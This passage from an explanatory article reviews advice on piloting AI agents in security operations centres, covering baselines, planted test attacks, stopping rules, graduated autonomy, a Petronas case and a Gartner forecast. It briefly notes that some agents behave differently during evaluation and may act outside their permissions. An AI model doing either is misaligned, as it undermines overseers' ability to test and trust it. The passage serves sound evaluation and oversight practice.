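2. **Ready.** They check that the team's procedures are documented and repeatable, that data is complete, that staff have the necessary skills, which many survey respondents said they lacked, and that someone is responsible for the system.
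3. **Validate.** They run a pilot with milestones, criteria for success and points at which they can cancel it.
4. **Scale.** They expand in stages and keep monitoring, since a model can become less accurate as systems and attacks change.

The order is sensible, because a company that hasn't written down how it handles alerts can't tell an agent how to do it or judge whether the agent has done it well. The advice on pilots is weaker. The Forum tells security chiefs to choose projects with fast, tangible benefits, but it doesn't mention using a comparison group or counting missed attacks. A pilot designed that way is better for winning support for AI than for finding out whether it works.

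In a sound pilot, the team would spend a couple of months before introducing the AI recording a baseline of how long alerts take to handle, how many false alarms reach analysts and how many attacks go undetected. It would then randomly assign alerts to the AI or the old process, so that a quiet month or a new detection rule affects both groups equally.

Measuring how many attacks a system misses takes extra work. Analysts can recheck a random sample of closed alerts, but attacks are so rare that this is slow. If they recheck 300 closed alerts and find no attacks, the true share of closed alerts that were attacks could still be as high as 1%. To show that it is below one in 10,000, they would have to recheck about 30,000 and again find none.

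Planting harmless imitations of attacks is more efficient. If the AI misses 3 of 100, its true miss rate for attacks of that kind is probably between 1% and 9%. The imitations should look like ordinary activity, because the agencies warn that some agents behave differently during evaluation.

The team should also agree on a stopping rule before it sees any results, because people who have worked on a project for six months can explain away almost any failure. The team might end the pilot if the AI misses more than 5 of the first 50 planted attacks, or if it acts outside its permissions even once.

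During the pilot, the AI could record the actions it would take without taking them. If those decisions prove sound, the team can let it act with a person's approval, and later take some actions without it. The agencies call this graduated autonomy, and they recommend taking autonomy away after failures.

The oil company Petronas, which reported faster responses with AI, did some of this well in a six-month pilot. It looked for tasks that suited AI by considering how much of analysts' time they took, how often they recurred, how consistent they were and how much risk they involved. It collected feedback from analysts throughout and expanded gradually.

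But the case study doesn't mention a comparison group, a count of missed attacks or a stopping rule. Petronas reports how much response times fell, but not how it measured them before or after. The improvement may also have come mostly from summaries and suggested next steps, which leave decisions to people. The company says it introduced agents that sort incidents autonomously later on and is still deploying them. Its results are therefore fairly good evidence for AI that assists and recommends, but they provide little evidence about AI that acts alone.

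### The Gartner forecast

To illustrate how quickly autonomy will spread, the Forum cites a prediction by the research and advisory firm Gartner that AI agents will make 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028. The Forum leaves out the headline prediction from the same June 2025 press release, that companies will cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls (Gartner, 2025). The Cyprus Mail's story on the release, *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025), included both predictions.

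The two predictions are compatible, since the projects that survive could still make many decisions. Neither is specifically about cybersecurity, and Gartner doesn't explain in the release how it arrived at either number. The release includes a poll of 3,412 people at a webinar, in which 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agents and 42% conservatively, but the poll measures spending in January 2025, not later cancellations or decisions.

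The 15% figure is also hard to interpret because Gartner doesn't define what counts as a decision. An agent that merges 1,000 duplicate alerts has arguably made 1,000 decisions, while a manager who shuts down a hospital server has made one. Agents could make more than 15% of decisions even if people still made every important one.

Gartner was pessimistic partly because it thought models were not mature enough to pursue complex goals by themselves, but they have improved a great deal since June 2025. Still, better models alone do not fix poor risk controls or an unclear purpose. Gartner also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling AI agents had real ones, and that many of the others had relabelled chatbots and ordinary automation as agents. A security chief can guard against that by asking the supplier to show which steps the product takes without a person, then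 testing those steps in the pilot.
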